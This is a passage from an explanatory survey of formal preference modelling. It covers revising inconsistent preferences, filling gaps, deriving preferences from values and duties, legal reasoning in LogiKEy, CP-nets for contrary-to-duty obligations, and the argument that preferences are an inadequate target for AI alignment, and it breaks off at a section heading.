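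The program therefore needs to know which statements matter most. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, adapt a well-known theory of belief change, in which a person accepts new information and gives up as few old beliefs as possible. (AGM stands for its founders, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson.) Their method starts with a full ranking and a new statement that the program has to accept:

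1. Accept the new statement.
2. Keep every old comparison that isn't part of a cycle with it.
3. Take the other comparisons between neighbours in the old ranking, starting with the most important. Restore each group of equally important ones if this creates no cycle. Otherwise, skip the whole group.

Suppose the program has Diner A's ranking and then receives statement 4. All three neighbouring comparisons are part of the cycle, so step 2 keeps none of them. If A cares most about matching the wine to the food, the program first restores fish-white ≻ fish-red and meat-red ≻ meat-white. It then leaves out fish-red ≻ meat-red because adding it would complete the cycle. The new ranking is meat-red, meat-white, fish-white, fish-red.

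Ties in importance can make the program drop more comparisons than necessary. If all three comparisons matter equally, the program tries to restore them together, fails and restores none, although leaving out one would have been enough. The only comparison left is that meat-white is better than fish-white. Because this isn't a full ranking, the program can't use it as the starting point for another revision.

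Haret and Wallner require only that the program be coherent in choosing which comparisons matter most, and they don't say which ones should. They also point out that one can work backward from a person's past repairs to the comparisons that person values most.

### Adding a missing condition

The four statements may also conflict because the diner left something out. Perhaps the diner likes fish only when it is fresh, and made the fourth statement in a restaurant that served frozen fish. The program might then add "if the fish is frozen" to statement 4. This removes the cycle for fresh fish, but all four statements still apply to frozen fish. The program also has to limit statement 2, "with red wine, fish rather than meat", to fresh fish. Then both cases are consistent:

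- Fresh fish: fish-white ≻ fish-red ≻ meat-red ≻ meat-white
- Frozen fish: meat-red ≻ meat-white ≻ fish-white ≻ fish-red

This repair keeps part of every statement and describes a believable person, who wants fish when it is fresh, meat when it isn't, and a suitable wine with either. But a program can remove any conflict by adding conditions, such as the date of each statement, and those dates don't help predict what the diner will want tomorrow. The program should add only conditions that can recur, and ask the diner to confirm them.

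### Tolerating the contradiction

A program can sometimes leave a conflict unresolved. Domshlak and colleagues ignore cycles as long as at least one option is unbeaten. None of the four dinners is unbeaten, because each is worse than one of the others.

In ordinary logic, a contradiction can affect even unrelated preferences, as an argument known as the *preference explosion* shows. Let Pref φ mean that a person prefers φ to not-φ, and suppose someone both wants and doesn't want dessert. Let φ be "I have dessert" and ψ be "the waiter spills soup on me".

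| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pref φ ∧ Pref ¬φ | the assumed conflict |
| 2 | Pref φ | from line 1 |
| 3 | Pref φ ∨ Pref ψ | from line 2, since a true statement stays true when we add "or" and anything else |
| 4 | Pref ¬φ | from line 1 |
| 5 | ¬Pref φ | from line 4, by asymmetry |
| 6 | Pref ψ | from lines 3 and 5: one of two things is true, and it isn't the first |

The person therefore wants the waiter to spill the soup. Since ψ could be anything, the person wants everything. The same steps work for a conflict between any two options, such as fish-white and meat-white in the cycle.

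To block the argument, we have to give up asymmetry or one of the rules of ordinary logic. One proposal is to give up the rule used in line 6, *disjunctive syllogism*. Logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement are called *paraconsistent*. In some of them, a statement can be both true and false. If Pref φ is both, line 3 is true because Pref φ is true, and line 5 is true because Pref φ is also false. Line 6 is false and not also true, so the rule has led from true statements to a false one.

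Defenders of this proposal say that disjunctive syllogism is still reliable when there is no conflict. They compare it to the principle that a part is smaller than the whole, which holds for finite collections but fails for some infinite ones. They also suggest that the argument uses "or" in two senses. Line 3 is true only because we already know that the person wants dessert, but line 6 relies on it as if we knew only that one of the two preferences existed, and not which one.

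The usual reply is that the contradiction comes from leaving out the context. People want dessert after a light meal and not after a heavy one, or on Monday and not on Tuesday. Once we include the time and circumstances, no contradiction remains for a paraconsistent logic to handle. A defender of paraconsistent logic can answer that people sometimes feel both desires at the same moment and in the same circumstances.

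Recording the occasion for each preference seems a better starting point for a program than adopting a paraconsistent logic. Most conflicts in a list of preferences probably come from different occasions, and with the occasions recorded, the program can determine which preference applies. A paraconsistent logic would stop it from inferring a desire for spilled soup from a contradiction, but would leave it with equal reason to bring the dessert and not to bring it. Even simultaneous desires often have different grounds, as when someone wants the taste of the dessert but not the sugar. The preferences about taste and health don't contradict each other, but the person may have no overall preference, which is a gap.

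A program that only follows chains of comparisons avoids the explosion anyway, because it has no rule for adding "or". But a conflict can still spread. If the diner with the four statements also prefers fruit to cake, other things being equal, the program can follow the cycle to any combination of food and wine, so it will conclude that every dinner with fruit is better than every dinner with cake.

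### What holds in every completion

When the stated preferences leave gaps, Boutilier and colleagues accept a comparison only if it holds in every full ranking that agrees with them. A comparison that holds in only some of these rankings is possible but not established.

Consider again the two statements that fit both diners, fish-white ≻ fish-red and meat-red ≻ meat-white. They have six completions.

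| Comparison | Completions in which it holds, of 6 |
|---|---|
| fish-white ≻ fish-red | 6 |
| meat-red ≻ meat-white | 6 |
| fish-white ≻ meat-white | 5 |
| meat-red ≻ fish-red | 5 |
| fish-white ≻ meat-red | 3 |
| fish-red ≻ meat-white | 3 |

The count of five out of six is a probability only if all six rankings are equally likely. The diner hasn't given any reason to think they are, so five out of six shouldn't be treated as nearly certain. For example, Diner A prefers fish-red to meat-red, which is true in only one of the six.

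This approach also assumes that the person has a full ranking, which the program only partly knows. *Completion* has a broader meaning in *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026), which models one agent's uncertainty about how another ranks arguments. A completion may include or omit the comparisons the agent is uncertain about. An example with two conflicting arguments has four completions: the first ranks higher, the second ranks higher, they tie, or they are incomparable. Allowing incomparability is useful for a program that doesn't know whether a diner has a hidden preference or none.

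### Acting despite a gap

A program often doesn't need to fill a gap. Suppose the diner adds that fish-white is better than meat-red. Three completions remain, and fish-white is best in all of them. The program still can't compare fish-red with either meat dinner, but it can choose fish-white without asking the diner anything else.

If the white wine runs out, the remaining options are fish-red and meat-red, which the diner hasn't compared. The program should ask the diner which they prefer. If it can't, it may order either, because it has no evidence that one is worse. It should then record that the diner expressed no preference between them. Otherwise, a later program may treat the order as evidence of a preference, as can happen with the forced answers described earlier.

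Acting on gaps in preferences can also go wrong over a series of choices. For example, the diner can't compare a meat dinner with either a fish dinner or a slightly improved version of the fish dinner. A program holding the improved fish might swap it for the meat, and then the meat for the original fish, because neither swap is for something worse than what it currently holds. The diner then gets a worse dinner than the one the program started with. The program can prevent this by keeping a record of the options it has given up and rejecting anything worse than any of them.

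### Filling the gaps with numbers

Other methods fill every gap. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, tried to build a single utility function from what he calls *partial preferences*. *Simple and composite partial preferences* describes these as preferences within a person's mental model of a situation, such as "this painting is better than that one" or "that was embarrassing". A researcher can bring them out by describing a brief hypothetical situation and asking for a reaction. Some questions are too complex for this, such as whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10 percent chance that all of them die.

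Armstrong first defined a partial preference much like a ceteris paribus one, as a comparison between two values of a feature with the background fixed. That definition couldn't express "the more people smile, the better", which ranks a long series of worlds. In *Toy model piece #1* (2019) he therefore allowed any preorder and treated all the worlds in a cycle as equally good. He later decided that allowing any preorder permitted too many kinds of structure.

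*Toy model piece #4* instead uses a rule that matches each world with a slightly worse one, such as the same world with one person fewer. The rule is one-to-one, so each world has at most one world directly above it and one directly below, and the worlds form separate chains or cycles. Worlds in a cycle get equal utility. Worlds in a chain get equally spaced utilities, and the difference between the highest and lowest is the same for every chain.

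A reader asked how this could represent "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches", since a one-to-one rule can't match apples with two fruits. Armstrong's answer was to split it into two partial preferences. The program must then combine them, which is harder than it sounds. *Toy model piece #5* gives an example with five equally weighted preferences among five options. With dishes in place of its letters, they are:

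- sole over trout
- sole over herring
- trout over herring
- trout over steak
- trout over lamb

If the program adds half a point to the score of the better dish in each pair and subtracts half a point from the worse one's, sole and trout tie, although the only direct comparison between them favours sole. If the diner also prefers trout to chicken, trout moves ahead.

Armstrong's alternative treats each preference as a target gap of one point between the utilities of two dishes. The program chooses the utilities that minimise the sum of the squared deviations from these targets.

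| Dish | Adding points | Minimising squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sole | 1 | 2/3 |
| Trout | 1 | 0 |
| Herring | −1 | −2/3 |
| Steak | −1/2 | −1 |
| Lamb | −1/2 | −1 |

The new method puts sole above trout and satisfies all five preferences. But it also puts herring above steak, while adding points puts steak above herring. The diner never compared herring and steak, so their order comes from the choice of method rather than from a stated preference.

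A reader of *Toy model piece #1* imagined a person who values social connection when everyone's basic needs are met and a good safety net when living in extreme poverty. These preferences concern separate sets of worlds, and the method gives both sets the same average utility, so some worlds of extreme poverty rank above some in which everyone has enough. Armstrong replied that the person should add a third preference stating that poverty is worse. *Toy model piece #5* keeps equal averages as the default, so the method still depends on somebody noticing that such a preference is missing.

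The other difficulty is that the utilities depend on how finely we divide up the worlds. In the older method, a chain of four worlds gets utilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2, so the top of the four-world chain is the best world overall. If we add two near-copies of the lowest world to the shorter chain, each differing by the position of one atom, that chain has five worlds and its top gets 4, which makes it the best world overall instead. Armstrong proposed treating such tiny differences as a separate preference with a very low weight. The reader pointed out that this postpones the problem until the program combines the preferences, and Armstrong agreed.

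### Four kinds of change

So far the person's preferences have stayed the same, even if the program knew them only in part. When they do change, the program may have to do one of several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four operations that Sven Ove Hansson distinguished in 1995:

- *Revision* adds a preference. Diner A might decide that meat-white is better than fish-white.
- *Contraction* removes one. A might no longer be sure that fish-red is better than meat-red.
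- *Addition* puts a new option on the menu, such as fish with rosé.
- *Subtraction* takes an option off the menu.

Contraction can require more than one deletion. If A withdraws fish-white ≻ meat-red, the program must also delete fish-white ≻ fish-red or fish-red ≻ meat-red, because together they imply the withdrawn preference by transitivity. Subtraction can lose a preference that still holds. A program that stores only neighbouring comparisons derives fish-red ≻ meat-white through meat-red, so it should record that conclusion before it removes meat-red.

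Hansson argued against using priorities to decide what a revision should give up, an approach Haret and Wallner later took. To accept meat-white ≻ fish-white, A could raise meat-white to the top of the ranking or lower fish-white to the bottom, a choice that has no counterpart in a priority order for old beliefs. He proposed keeping the new ranking as similar as possible to the old one. But similarity doesn't always settle the choice. Here, both changes reverse three of the six pairs, and no ranking that accepts the new statement reverses fewer. The program may have to ask whether A now likes meat with white wine more or fish with white wine less.

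### Suggestions and upgrades

A revision can also concern a general statement, as when a friend persuades Diner A to favour white wine. *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* (van Benthem and Liu, 2007) defines several ways of changing the ranking in response. The mildest is a *suggestion*, which removes every comparison that ranks a red-wine dinner at least as high as a white-wine dinner and adds no new comparisons. A *radical upgrade* puts every white-wine dinner above every red-wine dinner and keeps the old order within each group.

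Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, adds a *conservative* revision, which moves the worst outcomes that lack the desired feature to the bottom and leaves everything else in place.

| Change in favour of white | Diner A's new preferences |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | fish-white is best and fish-red ≻ meat-red, but meat-white is incomparable with both red-wine dinners |
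| Conservative revision | fish-white, fish-red, meat-white, meat-red |
| Radical upgrade | fish-white, meat-white, fish-red, meat-red |

The right change depends on what A now means by "white rather than red". The radical upgrade makes the statement true in the all-all sense. The conservative revision swaps only one pair, but A now prefers white to red with either main course, so the statement is true ceteris paribus. After the suggestion, A has no preference between the wines when the main course is meat, and A's old ranking is still one of the three completions.

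A suggestion has more effect on someone who is indifferent between two options than on someone who can't compare them. Van Benthem and Liu describe a person who considers taking a trip and staying at home equally good. When a friend says "Let's take a trip!", the suggestion removes the judgement that staying at home is at least as good as the trip, so the person now prefers the trip. If the person couldn't compare the two, there would be no such judgement to remove, and the suggestion would have no effect.

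Suggestions never break transitivity. If the program removes every comparison that ranks a red-wine dinner at least as high as a white-wine one, no chain of the remaining comparisons can restore one, because the chain would have to step from red to white at some point. But suggestions can make a complete ranking incomplete. Van Benthem (2008) reports in *For Better or for Worse* that some people see this as a defect, but he takes it as a sign of how fragile the assumption of completeness is.

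Adding comparisons without removing any is riskier. Diner A already considers meat-red at least as good as meat-white. If the program only adds that white is at least as good as red, meat-white becomes at least as good as fish-red. By transitivity, meat-red is then at least as good as fish-red, and all three dinners tie. The radical upgrade avoids this by deleting the old comparisons between white and red dinners.

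With this kind of logic, a program can also work out the effect of a suggestion before anyone makes it. Let φ be the suggested statement and ψ a simple fact about the dinner, and let [♯φ] mean "after the suggestion that φ". Then:

[♯φ]◇≽ψ ↔ (¬φ ∧ ◇≽ψ) ∨ (φ ∧ ◇≽(φ ∧ ψ))

For example, after the suggestion of white, no red-wine dinner is still at least as good as meat-white. Meat-white has white wine, so the second part of the formula applies. That part requires a dinner with both white and red wine, which the menu doesn't offer.

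### The old sushi

Some apparent changes of preference aren't changes in the ranking at all. Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, describe a person who wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that it was made with old fish, and no longer wants it. The person's ranking of complete outcomes is the same throughout:

eat fresh sushi ≻ don't eat ≻ eat old sushi

There are only three outcomes to rank, because the sushi's freshness doesn't matter if the person doesn't eat it. At first, the person assumes the fish is fresh, so they are choosing between the best outcome and the middle one. After learning that it isn't, they are choosing between the worst and the middle one. Only the belief has changed, as with the four-day-old oysters earlier. The person had the same conditional preference all along, to eat the sushi if it is fresh and leave it if it isn't.

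The program's vocabulary determines whether it records a change in preference. The ranking reverses if the program has only "eat" and "don't eat", but stays the same if it also has a variable for freshness.

Lang and van der Torre contrast this with a person who grows tired of one brand of mustard and starts to like another. No fact about the mustard has changed, so the program has to revise the ranking. Other cases are harder to classify. Alice, who is looking for a flat, cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery. This is a conditional preference if the model includes her wealth as a feature of the world, and a change in her tastes otherwise.

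Another proposed principle is that learning something the person already expected shouldn't change a preference, which makes belief-driven changes easier to recognise. For example, someone who wants sushi and assumes the fish is fresh should still want the sushi after hearing that the fish is fresh. The principle can fail if the news also changes what the person considers normal in less likely situations. Even so, when a preference reverses, the program should first check whether the person has learned something unexpected.

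A program can also test for a conditional preference by offering sushi made with fresh fish. If the person refuses that too, the program probably needs to revise the ranking.

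## Connecting preferences to values, reasons and duties

Two diners may both order white wine rather than red, one on a doctor's advice and the other for the taste. In his 1963 book, von Wright called the first preference *extrinsic*, because the diner has a reason for it, and the second *intrinsic*, because the diner simply likes white wine better. If the doctor withdraws the advice, the first diner may go back to red while the second has no reason to change, but a program that stores only "white ≻ red" will treat the two diners alike.

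Von Wright confined his logic to intrinsic preferences. Later models derive preferences from properties, values or rules, but they still have to take some starting point as given. For example, the first diner chooses white wine for the sake of health, and may have no further reason for wanting to be healthy.

### An ordered list of properties

Fenrong Liu (2008), in *Changing for the Better*, derives preferences from a *priority base*, a list of properties in order of importance. In Liu's example, Alice is buying a house. She cares most about cost, then quality, then neighbourhood, and judges each as either good or bad. To compare two houses, she goes down the list to the first property that only one of them has, and prefers the house that has it.

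| | Within budget | Good quality | Good neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | yes | no | yes |
| House 2 | yes | no | no |
| House 3 | no | yes | yes |

House 1 and house 2 tie on cost and quality, so house 1 ranks higher because of its better neighbourhood. House 2 ranks above house 3 because it is better on cost, although house 3 is better on quality and neighbourhood. Nothing lower on the list can make up for a price above Alice's budget. This is reasonable if she can't borrow any more, but most buyers would go slightly over budget for a much better house.

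Simple priority bases can also represent the two diners' preferences. Both want fish and a wine that suits the food, but Diner A ranks the fish first and Diner B ranks the suitable wine first. These lists produce their full rankings, including the two comparisons that B's CP-net leaves undecided.

A priority base explains a person's ranking only if that person would recognise its properties as reasons. The list "the best dinner, one of the best two, one of the best three" reproduces any ranking of four dinners that has no ties, but it doesn't explain the ranking because its properties only restate it. A program that searches for a base to fit someone's past choices can easily find such a list.

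Alice may also be unable to say whether quality matters more than neighbourhood. The rule then becomes that one house is at least as good as another if, for every property that only the second has, the first has a more important property that the second lacks. A sound house in a bad area and a shabby house in a good area, both within budget, are now incomparable.

### Properties that come to mind

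Alice has the same three properties in mind throughout, but Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2009) model a person whose attention can shift. At any moment, only some properties are *salient*, meaning that they affect the person's choice. The person compares options by the bundle of salient properties each option has.

Suppose a diner is choosing between fried fish, which is tasty, and a salad, which is healthy. While only taste is salient, the fish has one relevant property and the salad has none, so the diner prefers the fish. Then the diner notices the calorie counts on the menu, health becomes salient as well, and the salad wins. The diner knew all along that salad is healthier, and has had the same ranking of bundles throughout:

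tasty and healthy ≻ healthy ≻ tasty ≻ neither

When a preference reverses, a program should therefore consider a shift of attention as well as a new belief or a new taste.

Dietrich and List proved that a single ranking of bundles lies behind a person's changing preferences if two conditions hold:

- Two options with the same salient properties are equally good.
- When another property becomes salient, the comparison between two options that both lack it stays the same.

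Osherson and Weinstein (2011), in *Preference based on reasons*, call the assumptions behind this theorem remarkably weak. The assumptions still rule out some cases. For example, the second condition would fail if the calorie counts changed the diner's ranking of two equally unhealthy fried dishes.

Ranking bundles instead of single properties can also show that two properties are welcome separately but unwelcome together, which a priority base made up of those two properties can't express. The drawback is that the ranking is long, like a full list of outcomes.

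### A separate scale for each reason

Osherson and Weinstein give each reason its own utility scale. In their main example, a homeowner considers installing a fire alarm. As in their 2014 paper, they compare the nearest outcome with an alarm to the nearest outcome without one. The alarm is better on the safety scale but worse on the financial scale. A third scale takes both reasons into account and determines the overall preference. The scores below are invented to show how much the overall preference depends on that third scale.

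| | Safety | Money | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With alarm | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Without alarm | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

A homeowner who averages the scores buys the alarm, and one who looks only at the lower score doesn't.

The basic definition doesn't restrict the combined scale, so an alarm that is better for both safety and money can still be worse overall. A designer who finds this absurd has to add a rule against it. The designer can also leave out the combined scale, which is one way to describe somebody who sees reasons on both sides and has no overall preference.

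Comparisons are themselves statements, so a person can have a reason to want a reason. For example, low-powered cars are cheap, so someone short of money has a financial reason to hope that a low-powered car is also safer.

### Values in a court case

Judges have to explain their decisions, so court cases are a good test for models of reasons. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* presents a system that computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and David Fuenmayor built with the lawyer and legal philosopher Bertram Lomfeld. LogiKEy is a method for encoding different logics in one proof assistant. In Lomfeld's theory, a legal rule is a conditional preference between values. For example, if there is a pandemic and a voluntary shutdown fails, health security outweighs freedom of movement.

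The theory has four basic values in two opposed pairs, freedom against security and utility against equality. Eight more specific principles lie between them, and the model represents each principle as a set of two basic values. The court cases use five of these principles.

| Principle | Basic values |
|---|---|
| Will (free choice) | freedom, utility |
| Responsibility | freedom, equality |
| Stability | security, utility |
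| Reliance (trust) | security, equality |
| Efficiency | utility, security |

Preference logic compares propositions, so each principle must be represented as one. The proposition is true in exactly those outcomes that respect all the principle's basic values for a given party. For example, "stability for the defendant" is true when an outcome respects both security and utility for the defendant. Efficiency combines the same two values, so it has the same formula as stability, a simplification acknowledged in the paper.

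Benzmüller and colleagues chose the lift by asking how principles should combine. Let ⊕ mean "together with". They wanted three laws, the last of them optional:

- If A outweighs B, then A ⊕ C outweighs B.
- If A outweighs B ⊕ C, then A outweighs B.
- If A outweighs B and A outweighs C, then A outweighs B ⊕ C.

Of the lifts considered, only all-some satisfies all three, so "A outweighs B" means that for every outcome that respects B, there is a better one that respects A. The system also includes ceteris paribus operators, which hold a list of formulas fixed, but uses them only for testing, not in the court cases.

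The laws do not fully determine ⊕. In the model it means "or", so an outcome respects A ⊕ B if it respects A or respects B. With a complete ranking of finitely many outcomes, all-some compares only the best cases, and the best outcome with A or B is the better of the best A-outcome and the best B-outcome. Awkwardly, A and B together can then outweigh C only if one of them already does alone. The paper quotes an old question from the literature on law and AI, whether several less important values can together overcome a more important one. In this model they can do so only if the ranking is incomplete or there are infinitely many outcomes.

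The last ingredient links decisions to principles. Under facts F, decision D *promotes* principle P if this formula is true:

F → □≻(D ↔ ◇≻P)

The formula means that if the facts hold, then in every better outcome the court makes the decision exactly when some still better outcome respects the principle. The researchers arrived at this formula by adjusting the model until it handled their court cases well, so those cases can't independently test it.

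### The fox and the parrot

*Pierson v. Post* is a New York case from 1805. Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post sued, and the court found for Pierson. The model reaches the same result in eight steps:

1. The fox roamed free and was nobody's pet, so this is a case about taking a wild animal.
2. In such cases, a rule in the model puts stability for one party above will for the other. Every outcome that respects Post's will therefore has a better one that respects Pierson's stability.
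3. So if any outcome better than a given one respects Post's will, another better one respects Pierson's stability.
4. Post chased the fox, so he intended to possess it. In every better outcome, the court rules for Post exactly when a still better outcome respects his will.
5. Pierson caught the fox, so he possessed it. In every better outcome, the court rules for Pierson exactly when a still better outcome respects his stability.
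6. The court has to rule for one of them. From every better outcome, there is therefore a still better one that respects Post's will or Pierson's stability.
7. By step 3, there is in either case one that respects Pierson's stability.
8. By step 5, the court rules for Pierson in every better outcome. The model treats this as a recommendation.

The program can also prove the opposite ruling. For Post's side, the researchers dropped the claim that the fox roamed free, because a professional hunter was already in close pursuit. They also added a rule that, in hunting, efficiency together with will for one party outweighs stability for the other. This follows the dissenting judge, who pointed out that foxes damage farms. The program confirmed within about 20 seconds that a ruling for Post follows. It can check whether a ruling follows from a theory of the case, but the judge still has to choose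 the theory.

In the second case, *Conti v. ASPCA*, a parrot escaped from an animal welfare society and Conti caught it. The court returned the parrot to the society. For domestic animals, the model ranks the owner's reliance and responsibility above the finder's stability, and the prover confirmed this ruling too.

### What the checks established

The proof assistant includes tools that search for proofs and a program called Nitpick that searches for countermodels, situations in which a supposed law is false. The researchers tested the logic with both before applying it. They reproduced most of the results they tried from van Benthem and colleagues' 2009 paper, but Nitpick found countermodels to a few of the paper's claims.

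The model defines a *conflict* as an outcome that respects all four basic values for the same party. In tests of the value theory, the prover confirmed that responsibility and stability together produce a conflict, and Nitpick showed that will and stability need not. A conflict in this sense is not a logical contradiction, so it does not cause a preference explosion.

Nitpick's consistency checks for the court cases are weaker than they look. In steps 4 to 6, the court rules for someone in every better outcome, and either ruling requires a still better outcome, so a single better outcome would lead to an endless series of them. A finite model can't contain such a series, so in a finite model nothing is better than the actual outcome. "The court rules for Pierson in every better outcome" is then true only because there are no better outcomes, and the same sentence about Post is true for the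 same reason. Nitpick confirmed that Pierson's theory and facts were consistent by finding a model with three outcomes, but in any model of that size the recommendation is only vacuously true.

The proof is correct, and the recommendation can have content in an infinite model. The paper mentions a condition that would exclude the empty cases, namely that every outcome has a better one, but only an infinite model can satisfy it. A designer who wants to inspect small examples would do better to change the definition of promotion.

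### Duties as preferences

Some laws demand an action without mentioning values. In standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal outcome. The legal philosopher Alf Ross noticed the odd consequence that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it. If you post the letter in every ideal outcome, then "you post the letter or burn it" is also true in all of them.

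Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor (2022), in *Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic*, define duties by comparison instead. In their logic, p is obligatory if two conditions hold:

- Some outcome makes p true.
- If two outcomes agree on every feature that p doesn't mention, and p is true in only one of them, that one is better.

For a permission, it only has to be at least as good. Suppose the ranking for the letter is:

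post only ≻ do neither ≻ post and burn ≻ burn only

Posting the letter is a duty because it improves matters whether or not you also burn it. This doesn't make "post or burn the letter" a duty, because doing both is worse than doing neither.

The definition follows von Wright in holding fixed whatever the sentence doesn't mention, so its results depend on the wording. "Post the letter, whether or not you burn it" is logically equivalent to "post the letter", but it mentions burning, so burning is no longer held fixed. The program then has to compare "post and burn" with "do neither", and it no longer derives a duty to post the letter. Loreggia and colleagues offer a variant that holds fixed every feature that makes no difference to whether the sentence is true. Both wordings then express the same duty, and "post or burn" still isn't a duty.

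The paper also proves that a program can check in polynomial time whether a set of such statements is consistent, provided the obligations and permissions contain only plain factual statements. This result assumes a fixed number of features, so it gives little indication of how the running time grows as a designer adds more. The paper's conclusion, however, describes the same problem as NP-complete.

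If each duty concerns a single feature and its condition is a list of feature values, the duties can be represented in a CP-net. "If there is a dog, there ought to be a fence" becomes a row in the table for fences that ranks "fence" above "no fence" when there is a dog. A permission to do either becomes a row that ranks both options equally. The network and the preference model are equivalent only for the comparisons that the duties establish, although Loreggia and colleagues state that they are equivalent in general. Their logic assumes a complete ranking, but a network with two independent duties doesn't determine which breach is worse.

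### Duties after a breach

The rule about dogs and fences comes from an imaginary town of cat lovers. The mayor has banned dogs but requires any household that has one to put up a fence. Households without a dog must not have a fence. A duty that arises when someone breaks another duty is called a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. A contract that sets a penalty for late delivery creates one too.

Standard deontic logic can't represent such duties, because it divides outcomes only into ideal and non-ideal, and a household with a dog is non-ideal with or without a fence. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) shows that a consistent CP-net can represent all three rules. The network ranks the four kinds of household in the same pattern as Diner A's four dinners.

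| Rank | Household | Diner A's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Best | no dog, no fence | fish-white |
| Second | no dog, fence | fish-red |
| Third | dog, fence | meat-red |
| Worst | dog, no fence | meat-white |

The network inherits the priority of parents over children, so a household with a needless fence ranks above one with a dog and a proper fence. Another mayor might dislike needless fences more than fenced dogs, which would give a ranking with the same pattern as Diner B's. Nobody would have a dog in this mayor's ideal town either, but "no dogs" would not count as a duty, because households with fences would be better with a dog than without one.

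Breaches of duty are harder to represent when the features can't vary separately. A famous example from James Forrester has two rules: do not kill, and if you kill, kill gently. Nobody can kill gently without killing, so only three outcomes are possible. Loreggia and colleagues show that their logic can accept both rules without contradiction, but in the model they give, gentle killing and not killing are equally good. "Do not kill" is still a duty in that model because the comparison holds "gently" fixed, so the program compares not killing only with killing brutally. Even a ranking that put gentle killing first would satisfy both rules. A designer can avoid this by using one feature with three values, with no killing ranked first, gentle killing second and brutal killing last.

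CP-nets can also distinguish what is explicitly permitted from what is simply not forbidden. The mayor has explicitly allowed people to have a cat or not, so the table for cats contains a tie. Nobody has made a rule about bobcats, so that table is empty, and a household with a bobcat is incomparable with any household without one. A resident, John, wants to keep a bobcat and argues that whatever the rules don't forbid is allowed. Calegari and colleagues leave the question open, but Loreggia and colleagues, in a later paper, agree with John and put a tie in the empty table.

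Filling gaps with ties is risky when other rules depend on the missing one. If the mayor had made the two rules about fences but forgotten the ban on dogs, treating dogs and no dogs as tied would create the same cycle as the tie between fish and meat did for the diner who only wanted a suitable wine. Leaving the table for dogs empty avoids this cycle.

### The objection that preferences aren't values

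All these models still produce preferences, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences alone leave out much of what people care about. For example, they omit the meaning of *thick* concepts such as "cruel" or "generous", which both describe and judge an action. Utility functions add the distortion described earlier, since they rank even options the person can't compare.

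Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how alignment researchers treat values. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 later ones that cited them, and kept the 94 that were mainly about values. Most of these didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The sample probably exaggerates this somewhat, because the four starting papers are closely tied to training on human preferences. It also includes nothing published after 2024. Smart and colleagues also distinguish *monism*, the view that a single value such as happiness explains all the others, from *pluralism*, the view that love, knowledge and justice, for example, are each good in themselves. A utility function fits monism more easily than pluralism.

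Formal models can answer part of the objection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself lists CP-nets, and utilities that are intervals or lists of numbers, as ways to represent incomplete preferences. Priority bases, salient properties and separate scales also record reasons. How much they help with values that people refuse to trade off depends on what the refusal means.

Some people give one value absolute priority and would not trade a life for any amount of convenience. A priority base expresses this directly. Standard expected utility can't, because it assumes that a small enough risk of even the worst outcome is always worth taking for some gain. The 2025 paper mentioned earlier, which argues for incomplete preferences, also calls for *non-Archimedean* utilities, which drop this assumption. But absolute priority is hard to live by once we count small risks, because a program that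 always put avoiding even the smallest risk of death first would never let anyone drive to a restaurant.

Other people can't rank two values at all, and a partial order can simply leave the two incomparable.

The hardest case is a person who objects to the exchange itself. Someone offered money to end a friendship may find the offer insulting, which is different from being unable to rank the two. A program that has recorded only "incomparable" could accept the money, since nothing in its record ranks that option lower. Choosing this way between two wines would be harmless. The designer can add "sold a friendship" as a feature of outcomes and rank any outcome with that feature very low, but must know in advance which exchanges people find offensive.

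The formal models also don't capture what value words mean. In the LogiKEy model, "stability" is a label for a set of outcomes, and the proofs would still work with an arbitrary label in its place. The researchers had to decide that catching a fox promotes stability and that chasing one promotes only will. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems learn evaluative concepts and use them as inputs to decisions. That might supply some of the meaning, but with a layered model, people would still need to check that the system had learned the right concepts.

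The same paper proposes that AI systems should aim to meet standards suited to their social roles, rather than individual preferences, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. Deontic logics and CP-nets can represent such standards, but they don't show whether anyone agreed to them. In the cat lovers' town, for example, a few residents love dogs and never shared the majority's view. The mayor's network ranks their households in the bottom two places and contains no record that they objected.

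## Collecting preference statements and testing language models on them

Filling in a CP-net or a priority base requires knowing what the person prefers. The usual way to find out is to offer two options and ask which is better.

### What one answer establishes

Suppose a program asks "Fish or meat?" and both diners answer "fish". The question doesn't mention wine, so each diner has to imagine one, probably the one that suits the food. If so, they are comparing fish-white with meat-red, and the answer establishes only that fish-white ≻ meat-red, which leaves 12 of the 24 possible rankings. If the program instead records "fish over meat, other things being equal", it keeps six rankings and wrongly excludes Diner B's.

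The answer also belongs to one occasion, and the same diner might answer differently on another.

A better question describes both dinners in full. The two diners disagree only about fish-red and meat-red, so a program that picks one of the six pairs at random has a one in six chance of telling the diners apart. A waiter could ask about this pair naturally by saying that the white wine has run out and asking whether the diner still wants the fish, to which only Diner A would say yes.

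Diner A's answer still doesn't establish a ceteris paribus preference for fish, because it covers only dinners with red wine. The program has to ask again about white wine. If dinners have 19 yes/no features besides the main course, 524,288 pairs differ only in the main course, which is too many to ask about. It is more practical to ask for the general statement and then look for exceptions, for instance with "Is there anything that would make you choose the meat?" A single exception shows that the statement doesn't hold in general. The program should also accept "equally good" and "I can't compare them" as answers.

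### Training data read as logic

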